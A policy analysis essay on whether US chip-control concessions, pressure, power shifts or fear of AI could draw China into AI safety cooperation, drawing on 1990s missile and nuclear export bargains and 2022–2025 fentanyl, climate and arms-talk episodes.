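# What could move China toward international cooperation on AI safety: US concessions and the balance of power

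## What China asks for, and what a shift toward cooperation would mean

The United States and China build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems. An international arrangement to prevent criminals from misusing these systems, or humans from losing control of them, would achieve little without both countries. The Chinese government has called for global rules on AI since 2023, but its official safety talks with the United States have been limited. The two governments first met on the subject in Geneva in May 2024. They then held no formal discussion of AI risks for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter AI Safety in China. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a new dialogue in May 2026.

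Throughout this period the United States has restricted the sale to China of the chips that AI needs, and China has objected. Easing those restrictions might draw China further into safety talks, but so might more pressure, a change in relative power, or fear of the technology. Weighing these possibilities requires knowing what China says it wants and what would count as a shift toward cooperation.

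### China's stated position

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a Beijing forum for countries in China's overseas investment programme. China's UN ambassador then forwarded it to the Secretary-General in a *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). The document is short and general, but Chinese officials still repeat its main points.

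One of China's requests is that AI be governed through the United Nations. In the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supported "discussions within the United Nations framework" about an international institution to govern AI, but did not propose creating one. In its more specific *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), the ministry called the UN the "main channel" and backed two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN suits China because developing countries hold most of the seats there, and China demands a larger voice for them in the Initiative.

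China also claims a right to develop AI. Under the Initiative, all countries should have equal rights to develop and use it, whatever their size, strength or "social system". The reference to social systems matters to a one-party state that expects democracies to distrust its technology companies. One of the 2025 plan's thirteen points is devoted to safety, while most of the others concern development: infrastructure, data, energy, open-source software and help for poorer countries.

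China's remaining complaint is about exclusion. In the Initiative, China opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI, and supply chain barriers caused by "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The Initiative names no country, but the description fits the US chip controls. The 2025 plan is worded more mildly. It calls for countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers" and doesn't mention coercion.

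Foreign ministry spokespeople have been blunter. In November 2026, when a reporter asked about an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other parties, Mao Ning objected to "exclusive groupings" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026*). The next day Guo Jiakun called a new US chip rule "typical economic coercion", the state news agency Xinhua reported (*U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026).

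The documents support cooperation on safety more than one would expect from the record of talks. The 2025 plan includes sharing information on AI risks and threats, and platforms through which countries would recognise each other's safety assessments. But neither document proposes that one country inspect another's AI work. The Initiative calls for AI that can be "reviewed, monitored, and traced", but does not specify who would do the reviewing.

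Officials are also careful when asked about limits. In September 2026 a reporter asked the foreign ministry about calls from US technology leaders to slow AI development. Guo neither endorsed nor ruled out a slowdown. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he replied that no country or company could solve the problem alone and that governments should promptly strengthen safeguards against AI "getting out of control".

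### What the United States restricts

Export controls are government rules that forbid selling certain goods or technology abroad, or require a licence for it. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls on chips. On 7 October 2022, it announced two rules intended to restrict China's ability to obtain advanced computing chips, build and maintain supercomputers, and manufacture advanced chips of its own. In *U.S. Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022), the law firm Covington described the rules as a sweeping change. The bureau gave military use of high-end chips as the reason in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022).

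The rules cover more than American goods. According to Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing*, the bureau added chips and chipmaking equipment to its list of goods that need a licence. It extended the licence requirement to some products made entirely outside the United States, if their makers rely on American technology or software. It also restricted sales based on who the buyer is and how they will use the goods, and limited the help that Americans may give to advanced chipmaking in China.

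In addition to these rules, the US Commerce Department keeps the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations to which exports need a special licence. A Chinese company on the list can lose access to goods that other Chinese companies may still buy. China objects to such listings in themselves. In November 2026 Mao Ning attacked "discriminatory lists of various kinds", as the state-run Global Times reported in *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).

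The bureau issued more rules on chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2023, the same month as Xi's Initiative. The rule that Guo condemned in November 2026 addresses diversion through third countries by requiring licences for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. Guo called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", the Chinese government's usual term for applying American law to conduct abroad.

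China's drive to make its own chips is only partly a reaction to US export controls. The Congressional Research Service notes in *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) that the Chinese government issued a national semiconductor policy in 2014, eight years before the October 2022 rules. China would probably still want a domestic supply if the US lifted its controls, which limits what the US could get in return for easing them.

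### Who conducts China's AI diplomacy

Several Chinese bodies handle different parts of AI diplomacy. The foreign ministry speaks for China on global governance and led the Chinese side in Geneva. The Ministry of Commerce is responsible for trade. When the US moved in June 2026 to close what it called loopholes in its chip rules, the ministry's spokesperson demanded an end to "discriminatory measures", according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, promotes the 2023 Initiative. One of its bureau directors proposed using the text as a framework for technical standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, was among the departments that issued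 a plan for international AI cooperation in July 2026. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) lists data, computing power and open-source development among the plan's subjects.

*China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, from the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, reports that the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's side of the 2024 talks, supported by the technology, planning, internet and industry agencies. The American side came from the National Security Council and the State Department, and included senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. China's choice of lead agency fits the newsletter's conclusion that China saw the dialogue largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had once used climate talks. If so, China's readiness to discuss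 AI will rise and fall with overall relations, and a new round of talks is weak evidence that its leaders have become more worried about AI.

Scholars at state universities and institutes do not speak for the government, but they help shape its internal debate and often go into detail that officials avoid.

### Four levels of engagement

"Cooperation" can mean anything from a handshake to an inspection, so it helps to grade it. The cases use four levels of engagement:

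1. *Attending talks.* The Geneva meeting of May 2024 is the plainest example. Delegations exchanged views, and the meeting ended, as Geopolitechs notes, with no joint statement, no shared project and no new rules.
2. *Agreeing to a joint statement.* In Lima in November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.
3. *Exchanging technical information or alerts.* An incident channel, a direct line by which one government warns the other of a serious AI incident, would belong here. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University proposed communication mechanisms for AI incidents in May 2026, along with technical exchanges on how to evaluate the safety of AI systems.
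4. *Accepting commitments that others can check.* A cap on the training of the most powerful models, with foreign inspectors in data centres, would qualify. China already accepts something comparable in chemistry, where the Chemical Weapons Convention obliges it to admit international inspectors to sites it has declared.

Some of these steps require much more of a government than others. Attending a meeting commits a government to almost nothing, and diplomats can draft a statement loosely enough to bind nobody. To pass on a warning about a dangerous model, a government must admit that the model exists and that something went wrong with it. Inspection exposes facilities that both countries regard as strategic. Resuming talks after a freeze only restores the first level, which the two countries had already reached in Geneva.

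The levels apply to both bilateral and multilateral talks, and progress in one setting need not carry over to the other. After the September 2026 summit, a reporter asked Guo whether a bilateral dialogue with the United States marked a shift in China's stance and whether it could suffice for global governance. He replied that the UN should remain the main channel and that China was also willing to talk to the United States, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). He presented the two as compatible but did not indicate how one would contribute to the other.

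Cooperation between China and the United States could plausibly expand to include many countries. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, wants to take the Lima understanding to Britain, France and Russia and then into UN forums. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading Beijing think tank, argues that only China and the United States have the capacity to push the world toward an effective framework. AI Safety in China summarises both arguments.

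The two governments want to promote different approaches to AI abroad. In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of putting "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" on AI models and then spreading those abroad. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote in the same week that China would not accept a place in review or compliance systems that the United States alone had defined, and that AI governance must not become a closed club. A deal between the two countries could therefore stay bilateral, because each would resist the other's version of a wider agreement. China has meanwhile launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a multilateral forum that does not depend on American consent.

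### Four candidate causes

China's complaints about chip controls suggest that a US concession, such as easing them, might lead China to cooperate on AI safety. Scholars of international relations call it issue linkage when one party makes cooperation on one issue depend on concessions on another. Linkage can produce bargains when each side cares most about a different issue, but it can also let a trade dispute stall safety work.

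How far China makes cooperation on AI safety depend on US concessions is less clear than its rhetoric implies. The Chinese delegation objected strongly to the chip controls at Geneva, but it still attended and discussed risk. The 2023 Initiative covers both supply chains and safety without making either a condition of the other. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University, comes closer to linking them when it describes chips as the most readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity in the AI dialogue. It also shows why China may not see a US concession as one. When the US approved sales of the H200, an advanced chip from the American company Nvidia, to Chinese firms, it required a payment to the US government and testing of the chips in the United States, and Chinese officials worried about tampering. Chinese-designed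 chips already made up more than 41 percent of AI accelerator shipments in China in 2025, so the offer was worth less than it would once have been.

With pressure, the United States and its allies instead make staying out of talks less attractive until China prefers to join. If pressure is what moves China, its engagement should deepen after controls tighten, and most of all when allies tighten theirs too. But China may respond by retaliating or withdrawing from any existing talks.

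The effect of relative power is harder to predict, because a trailing country has reason both to want limits on the leader and to refuse any limit that would keep it in second place. Bessent maintained that China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. The two sides also disagree about the size of the gap. Trump said in May 2026 that the United States was leading "by a lot". The Fudan analysts pointed instead to Stanford University's AI Index, in which the top American model led the top Chinese one by 2.7 percent on a popular benchmark that March. A government acts on its own estimate of the balance, which outsiders rarely see.

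Fear of the technology could lead China to cooperate without any US concession. A model that helps criminals hack banks threatens Chinese banks too. If fear is the motive, China would probably move toward cooperation after an alarming event, and mainly on dangers that China itself faces. Some Chinese analysts reason this way. The think-tank essay on joint leadership cited Mythos, an American model with unusual hacking ability, as evidence that AI risk had become a global problem.

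These causes tend to occur together, so the events of a single month can seem to confirm any of them. In May 2026, around the summit at which Trump and Xi agreed to reopen talks, Reuters reported that the US had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy H200 chips, which looks like a concession. But the US was also applying pressure. The White House had just accused actors based mainly in China of copying American models on an industrial scale, and a congressional committee had advanced a bill to align allied controls on chipmaking machines. Bessent was boasting of the American lead, but he was also describing a protocol to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, a danger that Mythos had made vivid.

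The order of events can also mislead because governments prepare for summits. Officials may grant a licence because they already expect an agreement, in which case the expected cooperation explains the concession. Improving relations could equally produce both. Announced concessions are also not always delivered. When the Fudan analysts wrote later that May, Nvidia had not shipped any of the approved H200s to Chinese firms.

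Other evidence can narrow the choice, such as a written record of the exchange by the negotiators, or China suspending cooperation when the United States withdrew a benefit. Cases in which the United States made concessions and China did nothing are as informative as the successes, and so are cases in which China moved toward cooperation while the controls were getting tighter.

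## Missile and nuclear exports in the 1990s: restraint traded for technology

Through the 1990s the United States tried to stop China from selling missiles and nuclear equipment to countries such as Pakistan and Iran. It bargained mainly with things China wanted, which were satellites to launch, fast computers, nuclear reactors and better relations. These bargains are the closest precedent for using chips to win cooperation on AI safety, and three decades of records show how well China kept its side of them.

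### From critic to member

In the late 1970s China was outside the international agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons and somewhat hostile to them, according to Medeiros's *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (2002). It also needed money, and in late 1979 its cabinet told ministries to start selling surpluses abroad. By 1981 China was exporting nuclear materials without international inspection, according to a US intelligence estimate quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026). China also helped Pakistan build nuclear weapons.

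China then joined a series of arms control agreements. It acceded to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries forgo nuclear weapons, on 9 March 1992. It ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997. It signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear test explosions, in September 1996, but had still not ratified it at the time of Kan's 2015 review, *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*.

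American concessions explain little of China's decision to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). China had long argued that the superpowers should cut their own arsenals first and that the treaty discriminated against developing countries. *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus* (Medeiros 2001) points out that by 1990 the US–Soviet arms race was winding down and most developing countries had dropped their objections. China's isolation after its army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in June 1989 probably affected only the timing of the decision, which China announced in August 1991 during a visit by Japan's prime minister.

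China gave up more by accepting the nuclear test ban, because it had tested far less than the other nuclear powers and was still modernising its arsenal. Gill and Medeiros write in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China’s Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* that this was the first time China agreed multilaterally to cap its own weapons under verifiable conditions. They attribute the decision to pressure from many directions. Japan suspended grant aid after a Chinese test in May 1995, and Central Asian governments near the test site protested. After France stopped in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. Its military scientists had deep reservations, but opposing the treaty would have contradicted decades of Chinese speeches in favour of disarmament. China carried out a last test in July 1996 and then declared a moratorium.

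During the negotiations China also dropped its opposition to on-site inspections. The United States wanted inspections to go ahead unless members voted to stop them, while China wanted members to vote for them first. They settled on a Chinese formula that requires 30 votes in the treaty's executive body to approve an inspection. On paper this is the fourth level of engagement, a commitment that others can check, and China accepted it without getting American technology in return. The treaty has not entered into force, so nobody has used the inspection clause. Under the chemical convention, however, China had admitted more than a dozen inspections by 2001.

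### The missile promise of 1991

Restraint on missile exports was harder to secure. The United States and its allies had set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 without China's involvement. Its voluntary guidelines advise against exporting missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres.

The first trade came in 1988, after China secretly sold Saudi Arabia about 30 missiles with a range of 2,650 kilometres. In Beijing that September, US Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci obtained a private assurance that China would sell no more intermediate-range missiles to the Middle East. In return, the United States would let American-made satellites fly on Chinese rockets, which gave China's aerospace firms another way to earn money. But Carlucci never established what China meant by "intermediate-range", and Chinese firms were already marketing two shorter-range missiles,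 the M-9 to Syria and the M-11 to Pakistan.

In mid-1990 US intelligence detected an M-11 training missile and launcher in Pakistan. On 27 May 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced sanctions that barred two Chinese companies from buying American missile-related goods for two years. The administration also blocked sales of high-performance computers and new licences for satellite exports. Before the sanctions took effect on 25 June, an American envoy offered to drop them if China would adhere to the MTCR, but China refused.

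China agreed in November 1991, when Secretary of State James Baker visited Beijing. Baker announced that China "intended to adhere to the guidelines and parameters of the MTCR". The Chinese foreign ministry said only that China "may consider observing" them. Congress wanted the promise in writing, and Bush had to ask Premier Li Peng for it in person. China's letter arrived in February 1992, and the United States then lifted the sanctions.

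Medeiros treats the agreement as evidence that sanctions worked, and the timing supports him. China rejected the terms before the sanctions and accepted them five months after. But Baker's trip was also the first public visit by a senior American official since Tiananmen, and the visit may have mattered more to Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, than the satellites. Deng was fighting conservatives who wanted to confront the United States, and he needed to show that repairing relations would bring benefits.

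The two governments had also agreed to different things. China judged the M-11 by its published figures, a range of 290 kilometres with an 800-kilogram payload, just short of the MTCR's 300-kilometre limit. The United States judged it by what it could do, and because a missile flies further with a lighter load, an M-11 carrying 500 kilograms could pass 300 kilometres. Baker told Congress that the pledge covered the M-11, but years later he conceded that it probably did not.

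For most of 1992 China nevertheless appeared to comply. It cancelled the M-9 sale to Syria and held back on the M-11 contract with Pakistan.

### Taiwan, and the statement of 1994

In September 1992 Bush, who was behind in his re-election campaign, approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. China regards Taiwan as its own territory and considered the sale a breach of a 1982 American promise to reduce such sales gradually. Chinese negotiators began to argue that arming Taiwan was itself a form of proliferation. Some added that if the United States could interpret its 1982 promise loosely, China could do the same with its missile pledge. The sale, though unrelated to missile exports, undid much of the restraint that an American concession on satellites had helped to produce.

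Trust fell further in July 1993, when the CIA reported that a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American ships and aircraft tracked it, and it stayed at sea for about three weeks before American, Chinese and Saudi inspectors searched its cargo in a Saudi port. They found none of the chemicals, and the United States did not apologise. The episode disillusioned some Chinese officials who had privately believed the American intelligence over their own government's investigation.

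The United States imposed missile sanctions again in 1993 and lifted them after a joint statement with China on 4 October 1994. China agreed not to export missiles that exceeded the MTCR limits and accepted that a missile's "inherent capability" would determine whether it exceeded them, which closed the M-11 loophole in its earlier commitment.

Another loophole remained because China's position on the MTCR annex, which lists components and production technology, was unclear even to Americans. A 1996 State Department fact sheet included the annex in China's commitment, but according to a Senate report that Kan cites, the department had told Congress that China accepted only the guidelines. Meanwhile, Chinese companies sold Iran gyroscopes, test equipment and computerised machine tools. Gill and Medeiros concluded that these firms were selling aggressively without technically breaking any Chinese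 promise.

### The nuclear agreement, 1985 to 1998

The bargain over civilian nuclear power took the longest. The United States and China signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1985, which American companies needed before they could sell reactors to China. Congress refused to let it take effect until the president certified that China was not helping other countries build nuclear weapons, and it suspended nuclear cooperation after Tiananmen. The agreement was implemented almost 13 years after it was submitted to Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*.

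A crisis over Pakistan led China to make the first of the promises that secured the release of US technology. In 1995 a Chinese company reportedly sold Pakistan ring magnets, parts for machines that enrich uranium. Chinese negotiators replied that ring magnets were not on the list of controlled items, and the Americans admitted this. On 11 May 1996, under threat of sanctions, China promised not to assist any nuclear facility closed to international inspectors. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pledge by China Averts U.S. Sanctions* noted that this left China free to work with Iran, which had signed the NPT.

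The United States next used the dormant agreement to press China over its nuclear trade with Iran. In September 1997 China issued regulations on nuclear exports, and in October it joined the Zangger Committee, a group of countries that coordinates nuclear export controls. At that month's summit between Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin, China promised in a confidential letter to start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran and not to supply it with two power reactors. It also cancelled a plant to make uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment machines process. The NPT permitted all the trade that China gave up, provided it was under inspection. Clinton signed the certification on 12 January 1998, and the agreement could take effect once Congress's review ended on 18 March.

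Several Chinese officials told Gill and Medeiros that their leaders cancelled the Iranian deals mainly for the sake of relations with the United States, rather than to gain technology. Jiang wanted a successful state visit, the first by a Chinese leader since Tiananmen. The nuclear agreement was a US concession, but the American nuclear industry wanted it more than China's did. American companies had lobbied Congress vigorously to open the Chinese market, while China's industry had not pushed hard for the agreement because it could already buy from Russia, France and Canada.

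China seems to have kept its promise on Iran better than its promise on Pakistan. A Chinese official hinted in late 1997 that the reactor sale to Iran was only suspended, but the US government now believes that the Chinese state no longer takes a direct part in spreading nuclear weapons technology. In Pakistan's case, US intelligence named China as the principal supplier to the country's nuclear weapons programme for the second half of 1996, just after the May pledge. One alleged sale that autumn involved high-temperature furnaces, which can shape uranium or plutonium for weapons. Eurasia Review's *China’s Nuclear Technology Sales To Pakistan* recounts that press reports of a CIA finding traced the deal to the firm that had sold the magnets, but that the State Department had not concluded that China broke its pledge.

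The dispute later shifted to nuclear power stations. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, and the group's guidelines forbid building reactors in a country that keeps some of its nuclear sites closed to inspectors, as Pakistan does. China has built or started building five reactors at one Pakistani site. The United States accepts only the first two, which were contracted before China joined the group.

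### The missile pledge of November 2000

In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war. The United States called it an accident. China cancelled nearly all its talks with the United States on weapons proliferation, and they did not resume until July 2000.

On 21 November 2000 China declared that it had no intention of helping any country to develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and promised to publish export controls on missile technology "as soon as possible". In return, the United States waived sanctions for past transfers. China took 21 months to publish the regulations. The United States imposed new sanctions in that time, and the rules appeared on 25 August 2002, two months before China's president was due to meet George W. Bush. China's control list followed the annex of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR),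 which resolved much of the earlier dispute over the annex. China applied to join the MTCR in 2004, but the members have not admitted it.

China's government has since stopped exporting complete missile systems, according to US official reports summarised by the Congressional Research Service. Chinese companies still sell parts. In April 2026 the State Department described entities in China as Iran's primary source for a range of goods used in its ballistic missile programme. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, has argued that a government that fails to police its companies for 20 years is choosing not to. The pledges changed the Chinese state's own exports much more than its control over companies' exports.

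### Learning, adaptation and American pressure

In his 1996 article "Learning Versus Adaptation", the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston thought that most of China's arms control policy up to then was adaptation rather than learning. A government learns when it revises its beliefs about what makes it secure, and adapts when it keeps those beliefs but finds that cooperation now serves its interests better. A government that has only adapted can be expected to drop a commitment once the incentive goes.

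The missile record fits adaptation well. China's restraint weakened after the F-16 sale, and its diplomats walked out of talks after the bombing of its embassy in Belgrade. Medeiros found that Chinese officials had come to see many of their promises to the United States as political commitments that depended on good relations. Learning may explain more of the nuclear record. China wrote its nuclear promises into law, and by the late 1990s many of its officials accepted that the spread of nuclear weapons could harm China too. Neighboring India's nuclear tests in 1998 gave them one reason to think so.

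Medeiros, who later set out his argument in the book *Reluctant Restraint*, gives American policy more credit than most. He argues that US incentives and sanctions best explain the major changes in Chinese policy, but that three conditions inside China limited their effect. The first was whether Chinese leaders accepted the norm in question. They came to accept the norm against spreading nuclear weapons, but regarded missiles as ordinary arms and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) as a way for Western countries to protect their own sales. The second was whether the state could control its exporters, which was feasible in the small, centralised nuclear industry but difficult in the sprawling aerospace sector. The third was China's other foreign policy aims, above all its wish to arm Pakistan against India.

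He considers the objection that China was joining the world anyway and would have accepted these rules in time. His best answer comes from missile exports, where American efforts achieved the least. Hardly anyone except the United States was pressing China to limit missile sales, and Chinese firms had strong financial reasons to continue, so even modest restraint probably came from American pressure. The case is weaker for nuclear exports because several other forces also pushed China toward restraint. In *The Failures of the ‘Failure of Engagement’ with China*, Johnston (2021) points out that the claim that American engagement failed relies on a mostly unstated assumption about what would have happened without it. The claim that engagement succeeded relies on the same kind of assumption.

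China's concern for its image and its growing expertise in arms control also helped, though more slowly. The concern for image was strongest when developing countries were watching, as in the test ban talks. From the early 1980s Stanford University hosted scholars from Chinese foreign ministry and military institutes to study arms control, and other American institutions followed. By 2001 China had a foreign ministry department devoted to the subject and, Medeiros estimates, three or four times as many specialists as 20 years before. These specialists could explain to their government what a treaty required. Exchanges between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories also built expertise until the United States ended them in 1999, amid allegations of Chinese spying.

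### How far the comparison carries to AI

Experience in the 1990s suggests that a technology concession can secure a promise, but that events elsewhere can undo it. Taiwan remains as sensitive as it was in 1992, so an arms sale or military accident could derail an agreement to trade chips for safety, even if its terms suited both sides. A dispute like the one over the M-11 could also arise over AI. Governments could agree to restrict "dangerous" models and then disagree over whether to judge a model by its developer's published test results or by what a skilled user could make it do.

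The comparison with AI begins to fail because China depends less on the United States now than it did in the 1990s. In 1991 its rocket companies relied largely on American satellites for their foreign business, and its leaders needed American technology and markets to restart economic reform. China now designs a large share of its own AI chips. The nuclear agreement had already shown that US concessions achieve little when China has other suppliers.

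The sanctions also had a different purpose from today's chip controls. The United States imposed them in 1991 to punish a particular sale, so it could lift them with little loss once China promised to stop. The chip controls are meant to limit China's computing power, and easing them gives up some of that limit whatever China promises in return.

Commitments on AI would also be harder to verify than those on missiles and reactors. American satellites photographed Chinese missiles as crews loaded them onto ships, and analysts could count reactors and launchers. An AI model is a file that anyone with access can copy, and it is trained inside a data centre that may look like any other. Even in the 1990s, China's record was worst on exports that were hard to see, such as machine tools and technical advice, and AI is more like these than like missiles.

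Most of the bargains required China to stop selling things to other countries, whereas AI safety commitments could limit what it builds for itself. Of the 1990s agreements, only the test ban placed a similar limit on China's own nuclear forces. China accepted that limit after the other four declared nuclear powers had stopped testing, under a treaty that bound them equally.

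## Fentanyl, climate and arms talks, 2022–2025: cooperation traded and suspended

In the 1990s China's restraint on weapons exports weakened when it quarrelled with the United States over Taiwan. Under Xi Jinping, China has tied cooperation to other disputes more openly and on more subjects. After Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed eight responses in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022), issued on 5 August. China cancelled three sets of military talks: those between regional commanders, those on defence policy and those on safety at sea. It also suspended climate talks and cooperation on illegal drugs, transnational crime, legal assistance in criminal cases and the return of illegal immigrants.

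Cooperation on climate and drugs was unrelated to Taiwan, but The Diplomat (2022) pointed out that it mattered a great deal to President Joe Biden's administration, which made it worth withholding. Secretary of State Antony Blinken and climate envoy John Kerry said halting the climate talks punished the world rather than the United States. Foreign ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin replied that the step was part of China's "legitimate and reasonable countermeasures", according to *Chinese Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Regular Press Conference, Excerpts*.

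China had warned of this on 1 September 2021, when its foreign minister, Wang Yi, told Kerry by video link that climate cooperation was an "oasis" surrounded by desert, and that the desert could soon swallow it. Rappler quoted him as saying that such cooperation "cannot be separated from the wider environment" of relations. He wanted the United States to stop treating China as a threat and a rival, the state broadcaster CGTN (2021) reported. Kerry answered that climate was "not a geostrategic weapon", according to *U.S. climate envoy Kerry urges China to keep politics out* (Stanway, 2021). *Climate crisis*, Shi's column in the South China Morning Post, argued that China regarded climate as one part of a grand bargain, while Biden refused to trade concessions for climate progress, which left Kerry with little to offer.

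Xi agreed to resume climate talks when he met Biden in Bali in November 2022. The freeze on drug cooperation lasted another year and ended when the two countries traded concessions.

### A police laboratory and a working group

Fentanyl and similar synthetic opioids killed 72,776 people in the United States in 2023. In 2019, at the urging of the first Trump administration, China had put all fentanyl-related drugs under control as a class. Direct shipments to the United States almost ceased, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026). But Chinese companies kept selling precursor chemicals, which criminal groups in Mexico made into fentanyl and smuggled into the United States. The United States now needed China to police a huge and mostly legal chemical trade.

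An older American sanction was an obstacle to cooperation on fentanyl. In May 2020 the Commerce Department had put the forensic science institute of China's Ministry of Public Security on the Entity List (Yang 2023, *Two Chinese institutes removed from US 'Entity List'*). The department cited abuses in Xinjiang, where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs. The listing also covered the address of China's National Narcotics Laboratory, so the United States was restricting sales to a body whose help it wanted.

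Biden and Xi met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023, and the United States took the institute off the Entity List the next day. The United States said the listing had been "a barrier to achieving cooperation", according to Ching (2023) in *US Lifts Sanctions on Chinese Institute to Seek Fentanyl Cooperation*. The legal notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List Removal* (2023), refers only to a review by officials from several departments and doesn't mention drugs.

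House Republicans complained that Biden had traded the removal from the Entity List for China's help with fentanyl, according to Inside Trade's *Republicans decry trade of entity list removal for China's help on fentanyl*. Chinese state media instead presented the removal as the United States moving to "rectify its errors" (Yu, 2023, *US removes Chinese institutions from 'Entity List' over narcotics*). If China's government saw the removal as a correction, it may not have felt that it owed anything in return.

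China did act after the summit, however, according to *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis* (Liu, 2026), testimony to Congress by a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations. Shortly afterward, China's narcotics commission warned companies about selling chemicals that could be made into drugs. A joint working group first met in Beijing on 30 January 2024, and China reports more than a hundred exchanges of information since then. In September 2024 China brought seven more substances under control, including three fentanyl precursors. It added two more precursors in July 2025, which completed the list that United Nations rules required.

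The cooperation also included some police work. When American prosecutors announced charges against Hubei Aoks, a chemical company, in November 2024, they said China had told them of arrests there and of the company's dissolution. The cooperation reached the third of the four levels of engagement, with some joint casework beyond that.

It fell well short of the fourth level, because the United States could not check what China was doing inside the Chinese chemical industry. In March 2025 the State Department called Chinese enforcement "uneven and opaque", and said China had in many instances not acted against companies selling uncontrolled precursors. The US Drug Enforcement Administration was more positive about the new controls. It thought some Chinese suppliers had become reluctant to ship controlled precursors, and that many fentanyl cooks in Mexico might be struggling to find them.

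American deaths from synthetic opioids fell to 47,735 in 2024 and to about 37,000 in 2025. It is unclear whether the 2023 exchange contributed. A group of drug policy researchers argued in *Science* in 2026 that the fentanyl trade had suffered a supply shock, possibly linked to Chinese action. Liu cautions that overdose treatment and changes in drug use may also explain the fall. The timing is another reason for doubt, because the researchers place the start of the shock in mid- or late 2023, about a year before China controlled the seven substances and perhaps before the San Francisco summit.

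### Arms control talks and arms sales

The two governments had also held a round of nuclear arms control talks on 6 November 2023, nine days before the summit, but there was no second round. On 17 July 2024, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China would "hold off discussion" of a second round because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan. Liang (2024) reported in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* that China would talk again if the United States respected its "core interests".

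The sales were modest. Since the November meeting, the United States had approved $375 million of military electronics in two packages, $300 million of parts for F-16 fighters, and $360 million of drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before striking. Congress had also provided $2 billion in military financing. A State Department spokesman objected that tying arms control to Taiwan "increases the risk of arms race dynamics", and the United States did not offer to stop the sales.

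China may have had little interest in the talks to begin with. In January 2024 a White House official was still urging it to respond to American ideas for reducing nuclear risks, according to *China says halted nuclear arms talks with US*. China had a much smaller arsenal than the United States and was expanding it, so it had reason to avoid discussing limits. The arms sales gave it a justification for leaving the talks, and ending the sales might not have brought it back.

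This suspension was much narrower than the one in 2022. Counternarcotics work went on, and China announced its controls on the seven substances only three weeks after Lin's statement. The arms control talks were still frozen when Xi and Biden reached their Lima understanding on nuclear weapons in November 2024. The same month China's defence minister declined to meet his American counterpart, the first such break in a year, as Robertson (2024) reported in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*. China was choosing which talks to stop, since it had stopped eight after a visit by the third-ranking American politician but only one or two, on military matters, after routine arms sales.

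### The fentanyl tariff

In February 2025, President Donald Trump imposed a 10 percent tariff on Chinese goods, saying that China had failed to stop the precursor trade, and in March he doubled it. China published a defence of its record, and its foreign minister accused the United States of answering goodwill with tariffs. China also said that the tariffs had "dealt a heavy blow" to counternarcotics cooperation, but it did not end that cooperation. It imposed controls on two precursors that July, but those controls were already in preparation when the March tariff took effect, so they provide little evidence about whether the pressure worked.

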